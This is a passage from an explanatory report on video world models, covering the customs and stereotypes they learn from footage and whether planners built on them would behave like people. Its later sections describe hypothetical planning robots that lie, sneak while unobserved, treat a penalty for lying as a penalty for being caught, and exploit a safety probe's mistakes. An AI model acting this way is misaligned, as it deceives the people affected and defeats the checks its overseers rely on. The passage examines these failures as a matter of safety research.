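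People played most of the games used to build the dataset, but the Go program KataGo chose most of the moves that the network learned. KataGo had played 3.2 million of the approximately 10 million games against itself, and the rest came from people on an online Go server. For those games, Ren and colleagues kept the positions that people had reached but used KataGo to supply the best next move in each. VideoWorld was therefore imitating a program that had learned by playing for a reward, not mainly by imitating people.

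A smaller version of the network shows how much this mattered. The figures are the share of test positions in which it chose the move KataGo rated best.

| Training games | Agreement with KataGo |
|---|---|
| Human games with the original moves | 34.8% |
| Human games with KataGo's moves | 75.7% |
| KataGo's games against itself | 77.5% |
| KataGo's games and human games with KataGo's moves | 80.9% |

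Ren and colleagues attribute the low first figure to the mixed skill of the human players. The test also counts a typically human move as wrong whenever KataGo rates another move higher, so it does not measure how well the first network learned to play like a person.

VideoWorld learned the rules of Go, which people invented, including the ban on immediately repeating a position. It had much less opportunity to learn people's favourite moves and usual mistakes, because KataGo's moves had replaced the human ones. Training on the original moves would have been closer to imitation pretraining. A system can therefore master a human institution without acquiring its participants' habits. The same paper's robot experiments are weaker evidence about learning without language, because the model received written instructions such as "go push the red block right".

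### Designed rules and score displays

Video games also have rules that people invented, but they look more like a physical world than a Go board does. Google DeepMind's first Genie model, published in 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of online footage of two-dimensional platform games. Nobody had recorded which buttons the players pressed. Ren and colleagues explain that Genie inferred hidden actions from the changes between frames and used them to predict the next frame. A user could then steer a character by choosing among those actions.

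Much of the motion in game footage follows a designer's rules. In many platform games, for example, a character can reverse direction in mid-air, which a jumping person cannot do. A model trained only on these games has no evidence that real bodies move differently.

A score display can also make a hidden part of the past visible. Footage of the man who borrowed the knife has no such display. GameNGen, a model of the shooting game *Doom* that Google researchers published in 2024, predicts each frame from about three seconds of earlier ones, which is too short to count the shots a player has fired since the start. But the game displays the remaining ammunition, so a single frame contains a running total if the digits are legible at training resolution. To predict the display, the model has to learn that firing lowers the number, which is a rule the designers wrote.

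GameNGen was trained on footage of a software agent playing the game, so it could learn the designers' rules without examples of how people play. Microsoft's WHAM, published in 2025, was trained on recordings of people playing the online game *Bleeding Edge* and their controller inputs. Its footage reflected both the game's rules and the players' habits.

Not every world model is trained on game footage. NVIDIA removed video games, animations and cartoons from Cosmos-Predict2.5's general training data to keep the footage close to the physical world. It also filtered out clips with too much overlaid text. Only about 4% of the clips passed all the filters. Another model then captioned them, so Cosmos-Predict2.5 had language supervision throughout.

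### Footage with less editing

Footage that nobody made for an audience avoids many film conventions, but people still decide what the camera records.

| Footage | What it usually lacks | Human design that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable camera | Cuts, scripts and planned framing | Who wears it and when; the rooms and routines around the wearer |
| Surveillance | A camera operator and a performance | Where the owner points it; the layout of the building; which recordings people keep |
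| Driving | A story and staged action | Roads, signs and traffic rules; the choice of routes and conditions |
| Robot | An audience and a plot | The task, the objects on the table and the operator's way of moving |

Footage from wearable cameras probably comes closest to ordinary visual experience. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView, a set of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. The children don't compose shots, and clips of about two seconds leave almost no room for a story. But adults chose the toys and arranged the furniture, and a child often turns to look at whatever an adult holds up.

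A surveillance camera records whether or not anything interesting happens, so it avoids much of the selection that keeps mishaps such as dropped eggs out of other videos. The footage becomes selective again if people save only the recordings of thefts and accidents. The closest material to surveillance footage in NVIDIA's data is a set of about 40,000 clips from warehouses, factories and similar places. But the team found the original videos by keyword and had to split them into shots, so at least some were probably edited films about factories.

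For driving, NVIDIA used its own vehicles to record about 3.1 million 20-second clips, each filmed by seven cameras at once. The traffic is unstaged, but it follows rules that people wrote, and drivers follow customs that differ between places. The team then selected clips to match a planned mix of regions, traffic, weather and manoeuvres. This makes rare conditions such as fog easier to learn, but the frequency of fog in the dataset depends on the plan as well as the weather.

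Robot footage can preserve the failures that a cooking channel would cut. The Droid recordings used in V-JEPA 2's robot training stage included both successful and failed attempts. But a person was steering the arm, so each movement still reflected human decisions about how to approach an object and when to let go. NVIDIA removed robot videos in which almost nothing moved and sped up those in which the robot was too slow, so a model trained on them could misjudge how long a real robot takes to lift a cup.

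## Testing for customs and stereotypes learned from everyday scenes

Even unedited footage shows people following customs. Customs make behaviour easier to predict, so a model can reduce its error by learning them. For example, when a car turns out of a side road, physics allows it to take either lane, but in Britain it almost always takes the left one. A common penalty for a prediction is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. A model that gives each lane 50% gets a penalty of 1 bit every time. If 99% of cars keep left, a model that has learned this rate gets an average penalty of about 0.08 bits.

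Some customs improve a model's predictions less than others. In a shop, the person behind the counter usually hands over the bag and the person in front hands over the money, so recognising the counter helps a model predict whose arm will move. The distance between strangers varies much more. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 30 cm within each of two towns, and the towns' averages differ by 20 cm. A model that always predicts the overall average has a mean squared error of 1,000 cm², while one that predicts each town's average has an error of 900 cm². Learning this custom reduces the error by only a tenth, so a model may need much more footage to learn it.

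### Driving customs in one country and another

The British model from the example would do badly in the United States. If 99% of American cars keep right, its average penalty there is about 6.6 bits, far worse than guessing. A model trained in both countries can avoid this by learning to use scenery, such as the yellow centre lines of American roads, to predict which side cars will keep to.

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model of this kind from the driving company Wayve. The model learned from about 25 million two-second clips recorded in Britain, the United States and Germany. The clips were labelled by country, but the label was withheld at least 80% of the time during training, so the model often had to rely on other clues. The published examples suggest that it learned some national customs. Given only the speed of a car pulling away from a stop, it generated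 a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. American lights have no red-and-amber phase. Given a slow, sharp turn to the left, it generated a U-turn at an American junction, which also fits local custom, since a British driver would make a U-turn to the right.

The developers selected these examples, so they do not show how often the model gets customs right. For their measurements, Russell and colleagues held out certain areas of the three countries but no whole country. GAIA-2 is also not free of language, because its inputs included features from CLIP, which learned from captions.

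A test across borders has to separate the custom from everything else that differs. American roads would surprise a British-trained model partly because they are wider and carry different vehicles. An experimenter can deal with this by mirroring the clips, which moves the traffic to the other side and leaves the scenery almost unchanged. Suppose the British-trained model then has these average prediction errors:

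| Scenery | Traffic keeps left | Traffic keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| British | 2.0 (original) | 5.0 (mirrored) |
| American | 3.5 (mirrored) | 6.0 (original) |

The original American clips produce 4 points more error than the original British ones. Driving on the right instead of the left adds 3 points in British scenery and 2.5 in American scenery, so this custom accounts for most of the gap. Mirroring the clips also reverses writing and road arrows, so the experimenter should blur these in all four sets.

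Training details also affect which customs a model can learn. Some training programs mirror half their clips at random to add variety. In British footage mirrored this way, traffic would appear on the right as often as on the left, so a model trained on it could not learn which side the British drive on.

### Stereotypes in image models trained without labels

Stereotypes can help a network make predictions, just as customs can. If photographs show women at home more often than men, a network can use a person's gender to help predict the setting. Researchers first tested for this in still images.

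Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can. People who associate men with careers tend to sort faster when "male" and "career" share a button. A network has no reaction time, so the researchers measured how similar its features were for different pictures. For a picture $w$ of a person, they computed

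$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

where $A$ is a set of career pictures, such as offices, and $B$ is a set of family pictures. The size of the bias is then

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

where $X$ contains pictures of men and $Y$ pictures of women. A positive $d$ means that the men are closer to the careers. To check for chance, the researchers shuffled the men and women into random groups and counted how often the difference came out larger.

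The researchers tested two networks, iGPT and SimCLRv2, which had learned from the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet without using the labels. On 8 of 15 tests, at least one network showed the same bias as people. Both associated men with careers ($d$ of 0.62 and 0.74), and both associated white people with tools and Black people with weapons. Chance alone is unlikely to explain these results, because 13 of the 30 tests across the two networks came out positive, and only about three would be expected to do so by accident at the threshold the researchers used.

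The other tests are weak evidence either way, because most used fewer than ten pictures per group. With six pictures per group, neither network associated pleasantness more with white people than with Black people. In a separate test with 40 per group, iGPT showed this association strongly ($d = 1.16$).

Steed and Caliskan also gave iGPT portraits of artificial faces, cropped below the neck, and had it fill in the rest. The women wore a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of their completions, and the men wore a suit or other work clothes in 42.5% of theirs. The test used only five faces of each sex, with eight completions per face, but the stereotype appeared in the images the network generated as well as in its features.

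Later studies found that the training method matters as much as the pictures. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) compared 11 networks with the same design, all trained on ImageNet without labels. At a strict threshold, networks trained to match altered copies of the same picture showed between 8 and 12 of the 39 biases tested, while a network trained to tell which way up a picture was showed none.

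*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) found that networks trained on the same pictures could even have opposite biases. The effect size for associating light skin with pleasantness ranged from −1.09 to 1.31. All six networks associated women with family more than they did men, although the effect was small in some. But four of the six associated insects with the pleasant pictures more than they did flowers. Steed and Caliskan had used flowers and insects to check that their method worked, since nearly everyone prefers flowers. This result therefore casts doubt on how well the method measures pleasantness in these networks.

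Brinkmann and colleagues also used an image generator to turn men into women and women into men in about 159,000 training pictures, then trained three networks further on the results. The bias linking men with careers fell from 0.65 to 0.45 in one network, hardly changed in another and rose from 0.59 to 0.64 in the third. Changing the mix of people in the pictures therefore affects the stereotype but does not reliably remove it.

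### Stereotypes in video models

Recent work on video has mostly tested models that use language. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's generator Sora showed only women when asked for a secretary, and mostly men when asked for a doctor or a chief executive. *VMDT* (2025) found that larger models that describe videos in words tended to associate men more strongly with high social status than smaller ones did.

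It is hard to tell how much of this bias came from footage. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) trace it mainly to the text encoder. They measured whether the encoder placed a phrase such as "a nurse" closer to "a male nurse" or "a female nurse", then generated 100 videos for each of four occupations. Women appeared more often in the videos for occupations that the encoder placed closer to the female phrase. When they shifted the encoder's output to a neutral point, the videos became more balanced without retraining.

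That result shows that the prompt can control the bias, but not where the bias came from. Asking for "a female doctor" also changes who appears, and a shift in the prompt could just as well offset a bias that the video network had learned from footage. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the stereotypes of a generator trained with captions as evidence of what a model learns from video alone.

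Human preferences can add further bias. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, studied video generators tuned to human raters' preferences. They used prompts for 42 activities, such as "a person is baking cookies", and recorded the apparent gender and ethnicity of the people shown. The raters' choices favoured pictures of white people, and the scoring models trained on those choices amplified the imbalance. When a scoring model favoured men or women, tuning a generator with it made that gender more common in the generator's videos. Tuning also made people's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame.

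None of these experiments tested a video model trained without captions. The image results make it likely that such a model would learn some stereotypes, but they don't show which ones. V-JEPA 2 was trained with a different method from any of the image networks, and changing the training method can reverse the direction of a bias. Someone could run the association test on V-JEPA 2's encoder, using short clips in place of pictures.

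### How well video models match human social judgements

A broader test of caption-free video models measures how well their features match what people perceive in a social scene. Leyla Isik's group at Johns Hopkins University has run several studies on the same 250 silent, three-second clips, each showing two people doing something ordinary.

In the first study, *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), at least ten people rated each clip on how far apart the two people in it were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating or acting together, and how pleasant the scene was. Another 150 people wrote one-sentence captions. The team extracted features from 348 image models and 8 video models given the clips, and from language models given only the captions. They fitted a linear formula to predict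 the ratings from the features on 200 clips and tested it on the other 50.

A language model best predicted every rating of actions and social interaction. An image model best predicted the distance between the people and whether they faced each other.

The language models, though, were given human captions that already interpreted the clips. Someone who writes "two friends are play-fighting" has judged the clip to be friendly. Image models trained with captions did no better than other vision models, which suggests that the language models' advantage came from the captions supplied during the test, and that language in a vision model's training made little difference.

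In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) then tested V-JEPA 2 itself, using a version with about 300 million parameters. They showed 245 people three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out, based on what the people in the clips were doing. They used the 49,484 answers to work out how similar each pair of clips seemed to people, and compared this with how similar each network's features were for the same pair. The table gives the squared correlation between the two measures on the 50 test clips.

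| Network | What it received | Before tuning | After tuning on human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (language model) | Human captions | 0.134 | Not tuned |
| X3D-M (best untuned video model) | Video | 0.124 | Not tuned |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, small version | Video | 0.058 | 0.165 |

Human answers are inconsistent, so a network could be expected to score at most about 0.213. V-JEPA 2 reached 40% of that score from video prediction alone, and about 80% after tuning on human answers about the other 200 clips. The tuning changed under 2% of the network's weights. A version of V-JEPA 2.1 tuned to copy MPNet's similarities reached only 0.123, so the human answers provided something that the captions did not.

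Garcia and Isik conclude that the social information was already in the video models and needed only a little tuning to become usable. The small amount of tuning supports this, but that tuning also trained the models on human judgements. For a system that learns only by predicting video, the relevant scores are those from before tuning, which are low. The scores also measure agreement with one group of people, since the participants were recruited through an American university and had an average age of 19.5.

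The scores may be low partly because many networks represent people's positions poorly. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) described each person in the clips with six numbers, three for the head's position and three for the direction it faced. For 349 of 351 networks, adding these 12 numbers to the network's own features improved predictions of whether two people faced each other. For 304, it improved predictions of how far apart they were. If a network's features barely record the distance between two people, the network is unlikely to have learned how far apart strangers prefer to be.

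### A procedure for testing one custom

In many places, if a stranger is sitting at one end of a long bench, the next person to arrive sits at the other end. An experimenter could test whether a video model has learned this custom.

1. Film matched clips that begin identically. In one, the newcomer sits right next to the stranger, and in the other at the far end. The actors, clothes, bench, lighting and camera stay the same.
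2. Film both endings again with a large suitcase in place of the stranger. The newcomer's movements are the same, but the custom no longer applies.
3. Show the model the beginning of each clip and measure its surprise at the ending. For latent prediction, surprise is the distance between the predicted features and the features of the real ending. With a video generator, the experimenter can instead generate 100 endings and count how often the newcomer sits close.
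4. Train a probe to read the distance between the two people from the frozen features. If it fails, the encoder may have discarded the distance, and a lack of surprise in step 3 would say nothing about whether the footage contained the custom.
5. Repeat everything with other actors, benches and cameras, and with an untrained network.

The effect of the custom is

$$\Delta = \big[S(\text{near, stranger}) - S(\text{far, stranger})\big] - \big[S(\text{near, suitcase}) - S(\text{far, suitcase})\big]$$

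where $S$ is the surprise. If sitting close adds 0.8 to the surprise beside a stranger and 0.3 beside a suitcase, $\Delta$ is 0.5. The subtraction removes anything that makes one ending harder to predict for other reasons, such as a longer walk to the far end.

Without these controls, a model can pass by recognising the setting. Video tests often have this weakness, and *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (2025) offers versions of standard tests designed to reduce clues from objects. Camera style can also mislead. If the training footage of one country came mostly from dashboard cameras and that of another from phones, a probe could identify the country from the type of camera and appear to have detected a custom. The experimenter can check this by running the probe on the empty scene before anyone enters. If the probe still succeeds, it is using clues from the background or the camera.

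To find out where the custom came from, researchers would need to train two copies of the model on footage from two places where people sit differently. If the custom came from the footage, the two copies should produce different values of $\Delta$ on the same clips.

### Frequent acts and approved acts

A model that passes this test has learned what people usually do, but it may not have learned what they approve of, because training on video prediction directly rewards only learning what people do. The table shows how the two can differ.

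| | Most people approve | Most people disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Stopping at a red light | Dropping a cigarette end in the street |
| Rare | Running after a stranger to return a dropped wallet | Snatching a stranger's wallet |

A measure of surprise would be low for the cigarette end and high for both wallets, even though one person is being kind and the other is stealing. If a developer treated low surprise as a sign of good conduct, the resulting system would drop litter and keep lost wallets.

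Footage contains some evidence of approval and disapproval, because people smile, step back or shake their heads at what others do. A model that predicts these reactions has learned something about how people respond to an act. But a successful theft may draw no reaction, and a reaction need not express approval or disapproval. When Russell and colleagues had GAIA-2 steer a car into oncoming traffic, the oncoming car in the generated video swerved. The model had learned that drivers avoid collisions, which they would do even if nobody minded the bad driving. GAIA-2 also generated the dangerous manoeuvre as requested, because it is designed to predict what follows from an action.

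*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether models can tell which actions people approve of. The benchmark has 1,853 questions about clips filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint, covering safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination and communication. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best reason for it. People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and giving the same answer to every question would have scored 25.3%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

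The benchmark's questions and answers are written, so V-JEPA 2 could not be tested on it, and every model that Rezaei and colleagues did test had learned from text. OpenAI's o3-mini received only a written description of each scene and scored 41.5%, while GPT-4o, which received the video, scored 39.8%. Training on text about human conduct and a written description of the scene therefore seem to be enough for much of what the benchmark measures.

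A version for models without language would need filmed endings instead of written answers, and researchers could not score it using the model's surprise alone. They could instead collect people's approval ratings for the endings and train a probe to predict those ratings from the model's features. Each pair of endings should be equally rare, such as someone returning a wallet and someone snatching it, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting frequency. Researchers should also test the probe on norms that were absent from its training. If a probe trained on theft and littering could also tell a kind act from a cruel one, the features would contain something general about approval. The probe would still have learned from the ratings which kind of act people prefer.

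## Whether knowing human conduct makes a system behave like a human

A world model could learn every custom in its footage, and even who minds when someone breaks one, while a robot that plans with it follows none of them. Steven Byrnes, one of the safety researchers who worry about successors to language models, expects this. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that language models behave somewhat like people because of a peculiarity in how they learn, and that systems which learn by watching and act by planning will lack that peculiarity.

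### From predicting words to producing them

A pretrained language model writes by making predictions as it did in training and outputting the results. If people in the training text usually followed "I'm sorry I" with "was late", the model predicts "was late" and writes it, without anyone having to give it a reason to apologise. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

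A brain cannot turn predictions directly into behaviour in this way. Someone listening to a neighbour can predict the next sound, but making that sound requires commands to the listener's own larynx, which are different from a prediction about sound. People do imitate each other, but according to Byrnes they do so because they want to. A teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it, and less likely if someone she despises does it, even if she sees the same movements in both cases.

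Byrnes's main example is an observer watching a man called Ahmed in a queue. The observer learns what Ahmed seems to want, and that after a few minutes he gets ice cream and nobody is bothered. These are facts about what happens, and they give the observer a reason to queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's thoughts doesn't give the observer a reason to copy him either, just as a hunter can work out what an animal wants and still kill it. Byrnes thinks people find this hard to accept because most of them have an innate drive to fit in, so seeing a queue makes them feel they ought to join the end of it. A machine would have this drive only if somebody built it in.

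A planner's predictions do not supply its motives, almost by definition, because the world model forecasts results and a separate objective ranks them. Byrnes also makes a much larger claim, that a highly capable planner would by default treat people as resources to manipulate. For that to be true, the planner would also need a wide choice of actions and an objective that leaves out or mismeasures what people care about. Byrnes has in mind a system nobody has built yet, which learns from rewards and plans somewhat as a brain does, but he has made the same criticism of LeCun's proposed architecture.

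### The queue as a calculation

Take some footage of an ice-cream shop in which 95% of arriving customers join the end of the queue and 5% push in. An engineer trains a policy to imitate them. If the policy gives queueing a probability of $p$, its average error is

$$-0.95 \log p - 0.05 \log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = 0.95$. A robot that samples its actions from this policy will queue 95 times in 100, although its training never mentioned fairness. It will also push in 5 times in 100, because it has learned from the rude customers too.

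A planner instead gives each option a cost,

$$C = m + \lambda g$$

where $m$ is the number of minutes waited, $g$ is the anger that the world model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, and $\lambda$ is the weight that the developer gives to anger. Queueing takes 8 minutes and angers nobody. Pushing in takes 1 minute and causes anger of 6. With a weight of zero, the costs are 8 and 1, so the robot pushes in, even though its world model predicts both the custom and the anger perfectly.

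If these were the only options, any weight above about 1.17 would make the robot queue. A capable planner would find others.

| Option | Minutes | Predicted anger | Cost at $\lambda = 0$ | Cost at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Cost at $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the end of the queue | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Push in | 1 | 6 | **1** | 4 | 61 |
| Push in with a story about a sick child | 2 | 1 | 2 | **2.5** | 12 |
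| Slip in while people look away | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

As the weight rises, the robot changes from pushing in to lying and then to sneaking. It doesn't queue at any weight, because sneaking is faster and angers nobody. A more accurate world model would only make it better at judging when people are looking away. To make the robot queue, the developer has to penalise taking someone's turn, whether or not anyone notices.

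Byrnes describes the same problem in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), which restates his argument for a sceptical reader. In his example, a programmer writes a penalty for lying, but the search for plans with the lowest penalty turns it into a penalty for getting caught lying.

### Why video has no action labels

Footage alone is not enough to train the imitating policy, because the engineer also needs a record of what each customer did in a form that a robot can copy. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) explain that the usual methods for learning from behaviour assume a list of situations paired with actions, such as a car's position and the driver's movements of the wheel. Video does not separate situations from actions. In a film of two pilots flying a plane, each frame shows only part of the situation, the cuts jump forward in time, and an important action may be as small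 as a nod. If one pilot reflexively hits back at an attacker, somebody also has to decide whether that counts as an action that reflects his values.

These problems affect attempts to copy the pilots as well as attempts to infer their goals. A machine that copies people may also have a different body from theirs, and software would never do most of what people do on film.

Text avoids these problems because a model can produce the same typed letters it observes. Pretraining on text therefore teaches the model to imitate without an extra step, whereas engineers have to add imitation to a model trained on video.

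OpenAI showed one way to learn actions from unlabelled video in 2022, in its Video PreTraining project. It paid people to play *Minecraft* for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI then trained a network to work out those inputs from the frames before and after each moment. This is much easier than deciding what to press, because the later frames show the result. If the player is in the air in the next frame, for example, the player probably pressed "jump". The network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and OpenAI trained a policy to predict the labels from earlier frames alone.

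The policy learned to chop down trees and make crafting tables. It also learned pillar jumping, which means climbing by jumping and placing a block underfoot, without being rewarded for it. Training on video of people changed what the system did, much as training on text does for a language model. But the method relied on the program having the same keyboard and mouse controls as the players, and a robot arm doesn't share controls like these with a person buying ice cream.

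### Learning actions without labels

Engineers can also start without any labels and have a network invent its own code for actions. One network, $q$, receives two successive frames and compresses the change between them into a short code. Another, $f$, has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

$$z_t = q(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = f(o_t, z_t)$$

If the code has only eight possible values, its three bits are far too few to describe a frame. Training therefore pushes it to record whatever is hardest to predict from the earlier frame. In a platform game this is mostly the player's move, which is how Genie learned its hidden actions. In the ice-cream queue, six people may shift their feet at once, so the code could record the movement of the camera or of Ahmed's neighbour instead.

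A smaller set of robot recordings can then link the codes to motor commands. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a review of recent robot models, describes two uses of such codes. LAPA uses them to pretrain robot policies, while DreamDojo learns them from first-person video and uses them to control a world model. The same unlabelled video can therefore be used to train a policy that imitates people by predicting which code they would produce next, or a world model that accepts any code and so lets a planner try actions that nobody in the footage took.

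### World-action models

In 2026, many robotics teams began building what NVIDIA calls world-action models, robot policies that start from a pretrained video model. In the simplest kind, the video model generates a short video of the task being completed, and another network predicts which movements would produce each change in the video. LingBot-VA uses this method with the generator Wan 2.2 and 16,000 hours of robot data. DreamZero generates the video and the movements together. Fast-WAM learns from video but does not generate one when the robot acts, which makes it several times faster.

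In an April 2026 ranking of robots on real-world tasks, DreamZero scored 1,750 points, ahead of the 1,622 scored by Pi-0.5, a policy built on a model trained with images and text. NVIDIA's review describes this as promising but says nobody has yet run a clean comparison between the two approaches.

World-action models weaken Byrnes's contrast between text and video. If the video model predicts that anyone who enters the shop will join the queue, it will probably generate video of a robot joining the queue, and the robot will then make the matching movements. As in a language model, the prediction becomes the behaviour, though it first passes through one more network.

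In a small experiment described in the same review, the experimenters gave Google's Veo 3.1 a picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth and the order was right, but the robot's two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. Training footage of human hands probably caused the change, although one generated video can't establish that.

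It is not known whether knowledge of human customs transfers to robots as readily as knowledge of hand movements, because the published comparisons measure whether robots complete tasks. Robot demonstrations also contain few situations where customs apply, such as queues. The policies that build on Wan also inherit its language supervision.

A system that starts with a caption-free encoder could still imitate people. Being-H0.7, another model in the review, learned from 200,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoints and 15,000 hours of robot demonstrations. During training, a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder encoded the future frames, and the policy learned to anticipate that information from the present. An encoder from the V-JEPA family can therefore help train a policy that copies people or support a planner that does not, so an auditor cannot tell from the encoder alone how a finished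 robot chooses its actions.

### How V-JEPA 2's robot chooses a movement

LeCun favours planning. In his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he describes agents built on language models as policies and contrasts them with AMI's systems, which he describes as planners. He and Byrnes draw much the same distinction but disagree about whether the planner can be made safe.

V-JEPA 2's robot is a working planner, and Assran and colleagues describe how it chooses each movement.

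1. The encoder converts the current camera image and the goal photograph into features. Each picture becomes a grid of 16 by 16 cells, with 1,408 numbers per cell.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate movements at random. Each consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for its grip. The first draw is centred on not moving at all.
3. For every candidate, the predictor estimates what the features of the camera image would be after the movement.
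4. The planner adds up the absolute differences between the predicted features and those of the goal photograph. This sum is the candidate's cost.
5. It keeps the cheapest candidates, centres a new random draw on them, and repeats the process for 10 rounds.
6. The robot makes the resulting movement, which can be at most about 13 cm, then takes a new picture and starts again.

In symbols, the planner looks for the action $a$ that minimises

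$$\mathcal{E}(a) = \lVert P(a;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the predictor, $s$ is the position of the robot's hand, $z$ holds the current features and $z_g$ those of the goal photograph. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

Moving an object to a new place is too long a task for one photograph, so the team supplied three: the hand holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box. Octo, a policy trained to imitate recordings of robots, succeeded in 15% and 10%. These results show that a developer may have practical reasons to prefer a planner, whatever the safety advantages of imitation. They do not measure the benefit of planning alone, because the systems also differed in their pretraining.

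### Where people's habits could enter

Human conduct affects this robot mostly through the goal photographs. The person who took them decided that the robot should grasp the cup before carrying it, and a photograph of a cup to the right of a plate conveys a table-setting custom without words. If the goal photograph shows a smiling person and the predictor's output indicates that a movement would make that person frown, the planner rates the movement lower. A change in the shadows also lowers the rating, and it might cover more of the picture. The planner adds up all the differences in the features, with no instruction to give faces more weight than shadows.

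The recordings of operated robots affect the choice less directly. People steered the arm in those recordings, so the predictor is probably most accurate for movements like theirs. Assran and colleagues limited the size of each movement because large ones were rare in the training data. This limit keeps the robot close to what the operators did, but its purpose is accurate prediction rather than polite behavior.

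Knowledge of customs may not reach the planner. The encoder learned from a wide range of internet video, so its features may distinguish a queue from a crowd. But the predictor learned the effects of the robot's actions only from the Droid recordings of a robot arm. Those recordings probably contain very few people reacting to what the arm did, so the predictor has little data from which to predict that someone will object when the robot takes her cup.

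The candidate movements come from random numbers, not human examples, but a developer could instead draw them from a policy that imitates people. In the ice-cream shop, 800 candidates drawn from the policy described above would include about 760 that queue and 40 that push in. A planner that minimizes only waiting time would then choose one of the 40. The robot would be limited to things people do, but it would still copy the people who behave worst.

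### Guardrails written into the cost

Byrnes accepts that a developer could in principle make a planner value kindness for its own sake, as evolution did with people. But he says that nobody yet knows how to write the code, and that this is one of his main research interests. LeCun proposes adding guardrail objectives, which he defines in his slides as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" (LeCun, 2023). LeCun (2024) says that systems should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

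The 2026 slides show the planner checking guardrail costs at each predicted step, and the task cost only at the end. One way to write this is

$$C = T(\hat{s}_N) + \sum_{t=1}^{N} \sum_k \lambda_k\, G_k(\hat{s}_t)$$

where $T$ measures how far the final predicted state $\hat{s}_N$ is from the goal, and each $G_k$ is a guardrail with weight $\lambda_k$. A designer could also make the guardrails absolute and discard any plan that breaks one.

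Checking every step can catch dangers that are missed when only the final state is compared with a photograph. If a robot carries a knife past someone's face, a picture of the knife back in its drawer will not show it. A guardrail on the distance between blades and faces would detect the danger as soon as the predicted knife came too close. It would also apply to plans that nobody had demonstrated, which is an advantage over a policy that has only learned to copy. LeCun's proposal is a good one for hazards that sensors can measure, such as speed, force and distance, provided that the world model predicts them accurately.

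A guardrail against taking someone's turn is harder to write, because no sensor measures fairness. A video model's knowledge of people could help here. An engineer could train a probe to detect anger or consent from the model's features, then add the probe's output to the cost function. Garcia and Isik successfully tuned V-JEPA 2 to match people's judgements of social scenes, which suggests that the features contain enough information to make a start.

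But a planner that searches for low costs also finds the probe's mistakes. Imagine that one candidate plan in 10,000 is harmful but looks harmless to the probe. A policy that produces one action at a time would seldom come across such a plan. V-JEPA 2's planner scores 8,000 candidates before every movement. If they were independent, the chance that at least one of them was a plan of this kind would be

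$$1 - 0.9999^{8000} \approx 55\%$$

The candidate plans are not independent, which can make matters worse. If a harmful plan scores well, the next round draws more candidates close to it. For a robot that moves a cup 13 cm at a time, the mistakes would probably be minor. A planner with access to a bank account could do far more damage with the same error rate. In his 2026 essay, Byrnes gives the example of a system that aims to make people happy and discovers that it can drug them by force.

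Developers can retrain the probe on the mistakes they find, or have the planner reject any plan the probe classifies with low confidence. Both measures help, but rejecting unfamiliar plans also removes some good ones, and finding those is the main reason for using a planner. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes's criticism of LeCun, suggests changing the architecture to deal with such problems.

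### Working out the cost from footage

Instead of writing the cost function by hand, engineers could try to infer it from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by finding the preferences that would best explain the observed behaviour. But quite different preferences can explain the same footage. Ahmed may queue because he thinks pushing in is wrong, because he is afraid of making people angry, or because he enjoys standing in the sun. He would wait in all three cases, but a robot that had learned to avoid making people angry would push in when nobody was looking.

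Steinhardt and Evans describe how such errors arise. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, a program built to assume he knew the opening hours will conclude that he wanted a walk. In another example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time, so training does little to correct it. The short clips used to train video models would make this mistake more likely, because almost none of them would include day 100.

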